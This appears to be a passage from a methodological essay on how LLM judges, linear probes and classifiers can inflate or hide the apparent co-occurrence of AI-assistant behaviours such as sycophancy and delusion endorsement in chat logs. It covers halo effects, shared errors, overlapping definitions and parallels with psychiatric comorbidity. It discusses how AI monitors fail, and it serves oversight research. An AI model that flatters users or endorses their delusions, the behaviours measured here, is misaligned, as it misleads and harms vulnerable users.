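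The check also showed that the measure is unstable. The human raters' residual halo was between .00 and .26 in a model fitted only to human scores, and between .36 and .59 in the joint model. This is probably because, with only two raters, any impression they share is counted as the quality of the essay, while in a larger panel it shows up as a deviation from the other raters' scores. Residual halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared. Trained people show halo too, so human auditors can introduce it into the reference labels.

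In a smaller, exploratory test that was not pre-registered, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the essays again, with a separate call for each criterion. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from .31 to .16. The essays and models were the same, so the joint prompt seems to have caused about half of the correlation. The rest may come from real similarity between the criteria or from errors that remain when the prompts are separated.

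Halving the correlation would not make an association trustworthy. In the example with two unrelated behaviours, the lift is 9.4 when the false positives in conversations with neither behaviour have a correlation of .31, and it is still 5.3 when the correlation is .16. These figures are not predictions for chat logs, because essay scores are not rare yes-or-no labels, but they show how much false association could remain after a successful remedy.

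Reasoning before scoring might change the picture in either direction. Sunkavalli limited replies to 100 tokens, which left no room for it.

### When the judge leaves out the second label

A joint prompt can also make two behaviours seem less connected than they are. This is more likely when the prompt asks for a list of the behaviours that apply, because the judge then has to decide after each label whether to add another.

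In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models assign to each label while writing a list of labels. Their datasets included emotions in tweets and moral themes in Reddit comments, and each prompt contained ten worked examples. At each step, the models, especially the larger and fine-tuned ones, put nearly all the probability on one label and almost none on the others, including labels they wrote next. In one set of tweets, the label ranked second at the first step was not the second label written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to stop. Ma and colleagues conclude that these models choose one label at a time instead of weighing all of them together.

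The more worked examples with several labels the prompt contained, the more often the models' output had several labels, in roughly the same proportion. An analyst who illustrates a codebook with ten conversations, each showing a single behaviour, therefore partly determines how many overlaps appear in the results.

Ma and colleagues did not measure associations between labels, but the first section's table can illustrate the likely effect. In that table, 400 conversations have both flags and the lift is 4. Suppose the judge had listed flattery first and stopped there in half of the 400. Only 200 conversations would have both flags, and the lift would be 2.2. If it had stopped in three quarters of them, the lift would be 1.1, which is almost no association. The number of delusion flags would have dropped only from 2,500 to 2,200, which nobody is likely to notice.

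Some prompts tell the judge to choose only the label that fits best. No conversation can then have two flags, so the lift is 0 whatever the conversations contain. These labels can be useful for sorting conversations, but not for studying which behaviours occur together. Asking for an explicit yes or no on every behaviour prevents the judge from stopping early, though it still writes each answer with its earlier answers in view.

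Suppression and halo can occur in the same study, and they bias the lift in opposite directions. A joint prompt may therefore produce a believable lift only because the two errors cancel out.

### Better labels can still give a worse association

A serious argument for joint prompts is that they let the judge use more evidence. If two behaviours really tend to occur together, finding one is evidence for the other, and a judge that labels them separately can't use that evidence.

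Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, found support for this when they labelled text for five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. On 17,886 Reddit comments, asking for all five labels at once instead of one at a time raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the theme. For authority, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

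To find out why the joint prompt had a higher F1 than separate prompts, Chen and colleagues went back to prompts that ask about one theme, but included the labels that the joint prompt had given for the other four. F1 rose by between 0.09 and 0.29 over plain separate prompts, about as much as with the joint prompt. This suggests that deliberately anchoring the judge on the other labels improved its labelling.

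Asking for several labels in one prompt improves agreement with human annotators on some tasks but not others. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with asking a separate question for each label, using the largest Llama 3 model. The single prompt matched human annotators better on moral themes in Reddit comments (F1 of 0.59 against 0.51) but slightly worse on emotions (0.39 against 0.43). An analyst who only wants to know how common each behaviour is might reasonably use a single prompt.

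A judge can make fewer mistakes on each label and still distort the association between the labels. Suppose flattery and delusion endorsement each occur in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and together in 6,000. The judge labels flattery perfectly in every conversation and delusion endorsement perfectly in 80% of them. In the other 20%, spread evenly over the whole set, the text is too ambiguous for the judge to decide whether delusion endorsement is present.

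If a separate prompt asks about delusion endorsement, the judge's best guess in an ambiguous conversation is "no", because only one conversation in ten contains it. With a joint prompt, the judge can also use the flattery label. Delusion endorsement occurs in 60% of conversations with flattery, so the best guess becomes "yes" when an ambiguous conversation contains flattery and stays "no" otherwise.

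| | Truth | Separate prompts | Joint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels for delusion endorsement | | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| F1 for delusion endorsement | | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Conversations labelled with delusion endorsement | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations labelled with both | 6,000 | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| Lift | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Odds ratio | 32 | 25 | 58 |

The joint prompt is better than separate prompts on every measure of the single label. It makes fewer errors, has a higher F1 and gets the prevalence exactly right. But it overstates the lift, which separate prompts get right, and nearly doubles the odds ratio, which separate prompts understate by a much smaller margin. The joint prompt overstates both because it flags delusion endorsement in every ambiguous conversation with flattery, though only 60% of them contain it.

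In this example, the judge relies on a true association. But a judge that has learned from its training data that flattery and delusion go together may apply that association to logs where they don't. The analyst would then be measuring what the judge learned in training, and the finding would look like confirmation of a familiar pattern.

Measuring accuracy alone cannot detect either problem. Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on tweets that experts had coded for one or more of four variables, and asked for 4, 10 or 25 variables per prompt. With up to 10 variables, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of single-variable coding for all models but one. With 25, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and the eighth lost 15.5. A four-variable prompt padded to the same length did as well as the ordinary one, so the losses came from applying many coding schemes at once rather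 than from the prompt's length.

This result is reassuring for counts of single variables, up to about 10 variables per prompt. It gives little reassurance about associations between variables, because the study did not compare the associations in the machine labels with those in the experts' labels. The data were also unsuited to that comparison, because the tweets coded for stance had no labels for the other three variables and the extra variables in the longer prompts had no expert labels.

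An analyst can avoid most of the extra calls that separate prompts require and still check the result, by labelling every conversation with a joint prompt and then using separate prompts to relabel a random sample of a few thousand for the pairs to be reported. Rare behaviours need a larger sample. A lift that falls sharply in the relabelled sample suggests anchoring or halo in the joint prompt, and one that rises suggests suppressed labels. Because suppression can hide an association completely, the analyst should also check some pairs that showed none in the joint labels. Relabelling all 100,000 conversations for a single pair takes 200,000 calls, compared with 2.8 million for a codebook of 28 behaviours.

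## Errors shared by separate prompts and separate models

Labelling each behaviour in a separate call rules out anchoring, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Sunkavalli's essay judges still had a median residual halo of .16 when they scored each criterion in a separate call.

What remains runs through the text. For a conversation x, let p_A(x) be the probability that the judge flags flattery, and p_B(x) the probability that it flags delusion endorsement. With separate calls, the two answers are independent once x is fixed. But across all conversations that contain neither behaviour, the covariance of the false flags is:

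cov(A′, B′) = cov(p_A(x), p_B(x))

It is positive whenever conversations that are more likely to receive one false flag are also more likely to receive the other. The formula doesn't change if a different model labels delusion endorsement, because p_B(x) then describes that model.

Repeating a call won't average the errors away either, because a model that misreads a text once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven open-weight models judged the same 250 items repeatedly, and the verdicts on any one item were strongly correlated in every setting.

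### Two judges on one label, two labels on one conversation

Most research on correlated errors examines whether two judges make the same mistake about the same question, for example whether a second model also mistakes a polite reply for flattery. This matters when several judges vote. False co-occurrence instead depends on whether mistakes about different questions affect the same conversation, as when a conversation falsely flagged for flattery is also falsely flagged for delusion endorsement.

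One can be present without the other. Take the earlier example of two unrelated behaviours, each present in 1% of 100,000 conversations, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Suppose 2% of conversations contain a trap for flattery, meaning something easily mistaken for it, such as ordinary encouragement, and 2% contain a trap for delusion endorsement, such as a fantasy story. Every model wrongly flags half of the conversations containing each trap, independently of other models, and makes no other false flags. The correlations in the table are for conversations with neither behaviour.

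| Where the two kinds of trap occur | Error correlation, two models on one label | Error correlation, two labels | Conversations with both flags | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In unrelated conversations | 0.49 | 0 | 36 | 1.0 |
| Half of them in the same conversations | 0.49 | 0.24 | 271 | 7.6 |
| All of them in the same conversations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 516 | 14 |

A study of two judges labelling flattery would find a correlation of 0.49 between them in every row, while the lift ranges from 1 to 14. Inferring a false association from the judges' correlation requires assuming that whatever triggers false flags for one behaviour also triggers them for the other.

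If we also assume that both models have the same false-positive probability as each other on any given conversation, the correlation between labels can't exceed the correlation between judges. If the correlation between judges differs by label, the limit is the geometric mean of the two values. Published figures for pairs of judges therefore suggest only how bad the problem could get.

### How often judges repeat each other's mistakes

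*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities over the permitted answers, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All four judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, grouped into nine panels drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels with graded criteria, 84 in total.

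The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The expected figure is based on how often each model gives the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label, so it already accounts for a model being too strict in general. The share was 96.8% when the models read a whole rubric at once, 97.2% with more reasoning and 94.8% with higher-priced models. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

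Two features of the sample push these figures up. First, confident errors are the ones that other judges are most likely to share. Over all of Jev's errors, repeats exceeded the baseline by 8.6 points on one graded panel and by 18.8 to 34.2 points on the other six. Second, the human labels may be wrong. On panels with several raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, and if a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the answer right appears to share an error. Disagreement can't explain the repeats on texts where the raters were unanimous, though. The result also counts against keeping only the flags that a classifier is sure about, because the remaining false flags would be those that other models are most likely to repeat.

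*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger study of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, though its measure is harder to apply to chat logs. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, compared with 13% and 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

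However, two judges that are both wrong about a yes-or-no label always agree, so this measure is uninformative for such labels. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to machine labelling. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

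Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group, again on multiple-choice questions. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would have. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

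Later studies of models acting as judges also found substantial correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, although each was right more than 90% of the time.

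This evidence all concerns one label at a time. Given this evidence, errors on a single label are very unlikely to be independent across prompts and models, but it doesn't show whether errors in labelling flattery coincide with errors in labelling delusion endorsement.

### How separate detectors come to share errors

A company might fine-tune one base model into a separate classifier for each behaviour. If the base model handles sarcasm badly, the classifiers probably will too. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between judges built on different models.

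Classifiers can also inherit errors from whatever labelled their training data. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples, and one of the language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison was the related GPT-5.6 Luna. Rao and Callison-Burch list this as a possible source of the shared errors but can't confirm it, because the documentation doesn't give the number of such examples. For co-occurrence, the worst case is a teacher model that labelled both behaviours in a joint prompt. Its halo effect would enter both training sets, and two classifiers that never share a prompt could still reproduce it.

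Probes are a cheaper kind of behaviour classifier. A linear probe takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and scores them along one direction. Probes for different behaviours often use the same activations. If w_A and w_B are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations among conversations with neither behaviour, the correlation between the scores is:

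corr = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

In the simplest case, where activations vary equally in all directions, the correlation between two probes' scores is the cosine similarity of their directions. With normally distributed scores and 1% false positives, a cosine of 0.3 gives the two unrelated behaviours a lift of about 2.2, and a cosine of 0.6 gives about 5.8. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even perpendicular probes can have correlated scores.

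There is some evidence that probes for different behaviours rely on common features. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted a small Llama model to play deceptive and sycophantic characters, along with honest and blunt ones, and extracted the main directions in which its activations differed. Probes restricted to these shared directions often transferred better between deception and sycophancy datasets than probes trained on the raw activations. However, a feature that helps both probes find real cases can also cause false positives in both, for instance when the assistant is voicing a villain in a story.

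A probe may also learn something simpler than the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained their sycophancy probe with non-sycophantic examples in which the assistant agrees with a user's true belief. These replies read like sycophancy, so a probe that has learned to detect only agreement mislabels them. A delusion probe that detects only agreement would make the same errors.

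Surface cues such as an emotional tone or role-play can mislead two detectors on the same text, even if they use separate prompts and separate models. For example, the assistant may be playing a courtier who praises the king's wisdom and his power over the weather. Or a user may paste in a grandiose letter for proofreading, and both detectors react to the quoted words.

Conversation length can make false flags co-occur even when nothing in the text is misleading. In the first section's example, the judge wrongly flagged about 1% of 10-message conversations and 39% of 500-message ones. Suppose a log has 90,000 of the short conversations and 10,000 of the long ones, and neither behaviour occurs in any of them. Even if a different model labelled each behaviour, both with these error rates, the false flags alone would give the two behaviours a lift of 6.7.

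Surface cues can also shape the reference labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only surface form and tested them on five public label sets used to evaluate judges. When comparing two responses, the predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would get about half. They reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, whose designers had tried to control for length, the shorter response was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

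These percentages don't carry over directly to chat logs, because the same label sets looked sound when the predictors saw one item at a time, which is how judges label conversations. But if the human labellers and the judge all respond to emotional tone, the judge will score well on both behaviours in validation, and the errors it shares with the labellers will go unnoticed.

### The missing measurement

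A literature search found no study that measures how often separately prompted judges, probes or multi-label classifiers mislabel two different AI behaviours in the same conversation. The search did not cover content moderation, where classifiers label the same comments for insults, threats and other categories, so such a measurement may exist there. For judges, the closest result is the residual halo that Sunkavalli found in essay scores.

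*Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training* (2024) reports that image classifiers that assign several labels detect an object more reliably when a commonly co-occurring object is in the picture, but also report the object when only that other object is there. In an example from *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025), a classifier inferred a sink from a toilet after someone had removed the sink from the photo. These errors are differential because the false positive depends on whether the other object is really present. A classifier trained on conversations where flattery and delusion endorsement often coincide could make the same kind of mistake.

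The associations in a classifier's output can look right when many of the underlying labels are wrong. *Multi-Label Classification for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2024) describes a model that makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each way in which two passages might be related, such as purpose or manner. Its table of label pairs closely resembled the one from human annotators, but the model got both labels right in only 42% of the examples that had two. It had learned which labels tend to occur together but could not reliably tell which examples had them. A matching co-occurrence table from old data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will measure co-occurrence correctly in new logs.

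A shared tendency to choose default answers could also link the labels. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all relied heavily on default answers when labelling Bengali social media posts for category, sentiment, hate and sarcasm. "Neutral" made up 65% of the sentiment labels. If the same ambiguous posts get the default on every question, the misses are correlated across labels. Similar totals of default answers can't show that the same posts received them, and correlated misses matter little for rare behaviours.

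### Using a different model for each behaviour

Using a second model removes errors specific to the first, such as a general harshness towards emotional conversations, but not errors that the text would cause in almost any model. How much it helps depends on how common each kind of error is, and the evidence on that is inconsistent even for a single label.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling with 21 judge configurations, found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different providers. Switching from one leading provider to another may therefore do little to reduce shared errors.

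In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors were much less correlated when a leading model was paired with a smaller open-weight one, at only 0.07. This is partly because the leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and the open-weight ones about 34%, and with error rates that far apart the correlation can't exceed 0.49. If errors on the two labels were as correlated as the judges' errors on one label, going from 0.42 to 0.07 would cut the false lift in the example from 12 to 2.9. But the smaller model's lower accuracy can also make a real association look weaker. If its specificity for delusion endorsement were 97% instead of 99%, a true lift of 10 would appear as 2.0 instead of 3.0, even with fully independent errors.

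Requiring two models to agree on every flag only partly corrects false co-occurrence. In the bottom row of the table above, where all traps are shared, it would halve each label's false positives but reduce the lift only from 14 to 8.

Using a different model for each behaviour is worthwhile when the models are about equally accurate, but a lift that remains may still not be real. It is more informative to have two models each label both behaviours, in separate calls, on the same random sample. An analyst can then compare how often a single model gives a conversation both flags with how often one model flags it for flattery and the other flags it for delusion. For example, if each model alone gives both flags to 320 conversations per 100,000, the mixed pairs give both to 180, and chance would give 36, the excess over chance falls from 284 to 144. If the models have similar error rates, about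 half of the original excess came from each model's own labelling tendencies.

The remaining 144 could be real co-occurrence or errors that both models share, and adding a third model may not show which. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a version of this for checks on a single label. If a shared bias makes reviewers approve a wrong label as often as they would approve a right one, more reviews cannot distinguish the two, however many are added, and a method that treats the reviews as independent can assign ever higher confidence to the wrong label.

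## Behaviour definitions that overlap

Overlapping definitions create an association even when every label is correct, as in the example of the user whose sharp mind had supposedly caught his neighbours spying. With perfect labels, the error term in the covariance formula is zero and both J factors are 1, so the entire association comes from cov(A, B), the part that reflects the conversations. Using separate prompts, using separate models or correcting for error rates doesn't remove it.

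### Inclusion, shared criteria and unclear boundaries

Suppose a user writes that a radio presenter is sending him coded messages, and the assistant replies that he must be right because the timing is too exact for chance. The reply endorses a delusion, and it also looks like sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. The codebook's wording determines how far the two labels overlap.

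A codebook might define sycophancy as agreeing with any false claim the user makes, and delusion endorsement as agreeing with a user's claim that is plainly out of touch with reality. Every case of delusion endorsement is then also a case of sycophancy, a relationship called inclusion. With flawless labels, inclusion is easy to spot because no conversation has delusion endorsement without sycophancy. If 4,000 of 100,000 conversations contain sycophancy and 2,000 of those also contain delusion endorsement, the lift is 25, the highest possible for these counts, and the odds ratio is infinite.

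Labelling errors can hide the pattern. The judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 99% for each behaviour. With those rates and independent errors, only 47% of the conversations flagged for delusion endorsement would also be flagged for sycophancy, and the lift would be about 12. A reader could not infer from those figures that one definition contains the other.

A better test is to read the two definitions and look for a counterexample. Suppose sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If a frightened user asks whether the presenter is sending him messages and hopes the answer is no, an assistant that says yes endorses a delusion without being sycophantic. Sycophancy therefore doesn't include all endorsement of delusions. The two definitions still have a shared criterion, because confirming a delusion that the user wants confirmed satisfies both.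 Sycophancy also covers acts that don't endorse a delusion, such as gushing over a mediocre poem.

Sometimes the definitions don't settle which label applies. For example, a retired engineer says his theory of gravity will overturn physics, and the assistant calls it a breakthrough. One labeller sees overpraise for an amateur's hobby, and another sees the endorsement of a grandiose delusion. This is an unclear boundary. Unlike in the other two kinds of overlap, there is no correct label until somebody decides how implausible a belief must be to count as a delusion. Before that decision, even careful human labels depend on the labellers' habits.

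### A shared act in one conversation in a hundred

A shared criterion can produce a strong association even when few conversations meet it. In this version of the example, 1% of the 100,000 conversations contain a reply that confirms a delusion the user wants confirmed, which counts as both sycophancy and delusion endorsement. An act that counts only as sycophancy occurs in 3% of conversations, and one that counts only as delusion endorsement occurs in 2%. The three acts occur independently, and every label is correct.

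Call the three shares s, a and b. A conversation lacks sycophancy only if it has neither the shared act nor an act of sycophancy alone, and the same reasoning applies to delusion endorsement:

P(A) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − a) = 3.97%

P(B) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − b) = 2.98%

P(A and B) = s + (1 − s)ab = 1.06%

| | Delusion endorsement | No delusion endorsement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,059 | 2,911 | 3,970 |
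| No sycophancy | 1,921 | 94,109 | 96,030 |
| Total | 2,980 | 97,020 | 100,000 |

Chance would put 118 conversations in the top left cell, so the lift is 9.0, and the odds ratio is 18. Of the 1,059 conversations with both labels, 1,000 contain the shared act. The other 59 contain two unrelated acts that happened to fall in the same conversation. The covariance simplifies to

cov(A, B) = s(1 − s)(1 − a)(1 − b)

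which is zero only if the shared act never occurs or always occurs, or if one of the other acts is in every conversation. Even a shared act in one conversation in a thousand would give a lift of 2.5.

Correlated errors also produced a lift of 9.0 between two unrelated behaviours. The two totals and the lift determine all four cells, so the odds ratio of 12.5 in that example differs from the one here only because the number of flags was different. A judge with the right pattern of shared false positives could reproduce the table above exactly in a log where neither behaviour occurs. Telling the two explanations apart requires reading the conversations that have both labels. In the example with correlated errors, most of these conversations contained neither behaviour. In the overlap example, a careful reader would agree with both labels every time, but would usually point to the same sentence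 for each.

When the boundary between two definitions is unclear, the lift depends on how labellers handle borderline acts. Suppose the shared act is a borderline one instead, such as the reply to the engineer, and again occurs in 1% of conversations. The same assistant behaviour can then produce very different lifts. If labellers give every borderline act both labels, the lift is still 9.0. If they decide on each label separately and say yes half the time, it is 3.7. If they always choose exactly one of the two labels at random, it is 0.97.

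### The dispute over psychiatric comorbidity

Psychiatrists have argued about the same problem for decades. They call it comorbidity when a patient has two or more disorders. *Psychiatric comorbidity* (van Loo and Romeijn, 2015) reports that as many as 45% of patients meet the criteria for more than one disorder within a year. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) defines most disorders by a list of symptoms, and some symptoms are on several lists. For example, the lists for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder both include poor sleep, fatigue and difficulty concentrating.

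Lilienfeld (1994) argued that the term "comorbidity" encourages people to treat diagnoses as real entities too early. Labelling behaviours in chat logs carries the same risk. If a chart shows sycophancy and delusion endorsement as separate bars, readers will tend to assume that the assistant has two separate faults.

Those who regard comorbidity as an artefact also attribute it to causes other than shared symptoms. Van Loo and Romeijn list several, including the growing number of disorders in the manual, lower thresholds for diagnosis and the removal of rules that stopped one diagnosis from being added to another. Opponents of this view argue that disorders occur together because they have common causes or because one brings on the other.

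One way to test whether shared symptoms explain comorbidity is to delete them and see who still qualifies for each diagnosis. Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues (2010), in *Comorbidity*, discuss a study that did this with Israeli combat veterans who had post-traumatic stress disorder, major depression or both. Without the shared symptoms, 98% of the veterans who had ever had depression still qualified for that diagnosis, and 70% of those who had ever had post-traumatic stress disorder still qualified for theirs. Most studies of this kind concluded that shared symptoms explain little of the comorbidity.

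Those percentages can't support that conclusion, because they describe each diagnosis separately. In the example above, deleting the shared act leaves 76% of the sycophancy cases and 67% of the delusion endorsement cases in place, but the lift falls from 9.0 to 1.0. The veterans' study needed to report how strongly the two diagnoses were associated before and after the deletion.

Cramer and colleagues raise two other objections. The first is that the result depends on how many symptoms a diagnosis requires. Someone with eight symptoms of depression, three of them shared, has five left once those are removed, which is enough if the manual requires five but not if it requires six. The second, more important objection is that a shared symptom may have caused the others. Poor sleep might lead to exhaustion and low mood, which count towards one diagnosis, and to constant worry, which counts towards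 the other. Deleting poor sleep from the records afterwards leaves both diagnoses in place, although it connected them.

They therefore reject the choice between comorbidity as a real phenomenon and comorbidity as an artefact. In their view, a disorder is a network of symptoms that cause one another, and comorbidity spreads through the symptoms that two networks share. Using interviews with 9,282 Americans, they drew such a network for depression and generalised anxiety. When they removed the shared symptoms, few strong links between the two disorders remained. Among people who had at least one shared symptom under both disorders, the other symptoms were more common and more closely linked than in the whole sample.

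The comparison with that subgroup is weaker evidence than it appears. The interview skipped the questions on anxiety symptoms for people who reported no chronic anxiety, so anyone with a shared symptom recorded under both disorders had already passed the screening questions for both. Such people would have more symptoms of every kind even if the shared symptoms did not cause any others.

Van Loo and Romeijn invented two disorders with no symptom in common. They defined one as depressed mood with insomnia and the other as anxiety with difficulty concentrating, and counted both in a survey of 7,072 Dutch adults. The first occurred in 1,923 people, the second in 1,675 and both in 1,084. Chance would give about 455, so the lift is 2.4. Double counting can't explain this, though part of it may come from people who say yes to every complaint in an interview.

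Van Loo and Romeijn then loosened the second disorder's definition so that insomnia could take the place of difficulty concentrating. People with depressed mood, insomnia and anxiety now had both disorders, although their symptoms had not changed. They conclude that comorbidity depends on both the definitions and the population, since a looser definition adds no overlap if nobody has the extra combination of symptoms.

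### Mapping the overlaps in a whole codebook

Checking a codebook one pair of definitions at a time can miss indirect connections. In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) mapped the symptoms of all 201 disorders in the DSM-IV. Some criteria were the same symptom, some were special cases of others (insomnia is one form of sleep disturbance), and some differed only in their cause, such as insomnia and insomnia due to alcohol withdrawal. After merging duplicates and splitting compound criteria, they linked any two of the resulting 439 symptoms that belonged to the same disorder. Symptoms shared between disorders connected 208 of the 439 into one network.

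The closer two disorders were in this network, the more often people tended to have both. Across 28 pairs of common disorders, the correlation between distance and comorbidity was −0.72. It was still −0.66 among pairs with no symptom in common, so shared symptoms do not fully explain the pattern. But Borsboom and colleagues caution that the manual was itself based partly on observed correlations. Disorders may be close together in it because clinicians had already seen them in the same patients.

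Codebooks for chat logs can have the same circularity. Analysts often read transcripts before they write their definitions, and if a few striking conversations contain both flattery and delusions, examples of one may end up in the definition of the other. An analyst can easily copy the mapping by listing the acts that satisfy each definition and marking every act that appears under two of them, even for a codebook as long as Moore and colleagues', which has 28 codes. The analyst should do this before anyone computes a lift, so that the results don't influence which acts count as shared.

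### Recomputing without the shared act

An analyst who knows which acts are shared can stop them from creating an association in several ways. The table applies each one to the example, where the correct lift is 1 because the remaining acts are unrelated.

| Rule | Sycophancy | Delusion endorsement | Both | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original definitions | 3,970 | 2,980 | 1,059 | 9.0 |
| Shared act counts as neither | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 1.0 |
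| Shared act counts only as sycophancy | 3,970 | 2,000 | 79 | 1.0 |
| Overlap requires two different passages | 3,970 | 2,980 | 109 | 0.92 |
| Conversations with sycophancy can't also have delusion endorsement | 3,970 | 1,921 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the shared act from both definitions gives the right lift but damages the definitions. The psychologist Robert Bornstein made this objection in a reply to Cramer and colleagues. The DSM no longer listed frantic efforts to avoid abandonment among the criteria for dependent personality disorder, because patients with borderline personality disorder show them too. Bornstein compared this to removing laboured breathing from the symptoms of pneumonia because people with emphysema also have it. A company that no longer counted endorsing delusions as sycophancy would miss one of the most harmful forms of sycophancy. It can avoid this by keeping the full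 definitions for monitoring and dropping the shared act only when it computes the association.

The analyst should leave the shared act out of the counts but keep the conversations in which it occurs. Suppose the shared act really does lead to others, so that acts that count only as sycophancy occur in 30% of the conversations that contain it and 3% of the rest, and acts that count only as delusion endorsement occur in 20% and 2%. If the analyst ignores the shared act but keeps the 1,000 conversations that contain it, the lift is 1.7, which correctly shows that something connects the remaining acts. Removing those conversations as well lowers the lift to 1.0 and hides the connection. Cramer and colleagues saw the same problem with deleting shared symptoms, but in a chat log the analyst can at least compare the two figures.

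Requiring a separate passage as evidence for each label is easier to add to an existing prompt. The judge quotes the sentence that justifies each label, and a conversation counts as an overlap only if the two quotations differ. The lift in the example is then slightly below 1, because the shared act still adds to both totals but no longer makes an overlap by itself. The rule fails in long conversations if the assistant repeats the shared act, because the judge can quote one instance for sycophancy and another for delusion endorsement. A safer rule is that neither passage may satisfy both definitions on its own. A judge may also justify a label with any sentence it hasn't already quoted, so someone needs to check a sample of the quotations.

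### Coding the smallest acts

A more thorough remedy is to label acts instead of behaviours and derive the behaviours afterwards. The judge would decide separately whether the assistant praised the user excessively, gave up a correct answer under pressure, confirmed a delusion the user wanted confirmed, or confirmed one the user feared. Any of the first three acts would count as sycophancy, and either of the last two as delusion endorsement. The third act, which belongs to both, would have its own column in the data, so an analyst could include or exclude it without running the judge again.

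*A Network View on Psychiatric Disorders* similarly proposes that the DSM list elementary syndromes and treat disorders as mixtures of them. Evaluators of language models already work with small units. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe "atomic" criteria, which are used to judge whether something is present rather than how much of it there is. They say the units in a good set of criteria should be mutually independent. A codebook can ensure that a judge can assess each act separately, but it can't ensure that the acts occur independently, and whether they do is what the analyst wants to find out.

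Smaller units can also separate acts that only looked the same. In another reply to Cramer and colleagues, Dennis McFarland and Loretta Malta pointed out that "sleep disturbance" covers different experiences. Unlike people with ordinary insomnia, people with post-traumatic stress disorder may lie awake listening for strange sounds or because they fear nightmares. Recording the reason would reduce the overlap between diagnoses. In a chat log, "agrees with a false claim" might cover both a factual error and an attempt to comfort someone in distress.

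Labelling acts separately to remove definitional overlap creates more opportunities for error. If a behaviour is present whenever any of four acts is, and the judge has 99% specificity for each with independent errors, its specificity for the behaviour is only 96%. Errors on an act shared by two behaviours do more damage because they carry over to both derived labels, creating perfectly correlated errors. A false-positive rate of 1% for the shared act would wrongly assign both behaviours to 990 of the 99,000 conversations without it. The analyst can avoid this by measuring associations between the acts themselves and leaving out the shared act, but individual acts are rarer than behaviours, so counts are smaller and more high lifts occur by chance.

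### Whether the judge follows the new definition

All of these changes assume that a judge applies the definition in its prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by swapping definitions among labels, so that a label such as "rally" came with the definition of a different kind of protest. They used three sets of political texts and ten rearrangements of each codebook. On news reports of protests, the small open-weight model Mistral-7B followed the swapped definition 11% of the time and kept to the label's original meaning 56% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the other answers matched neither.

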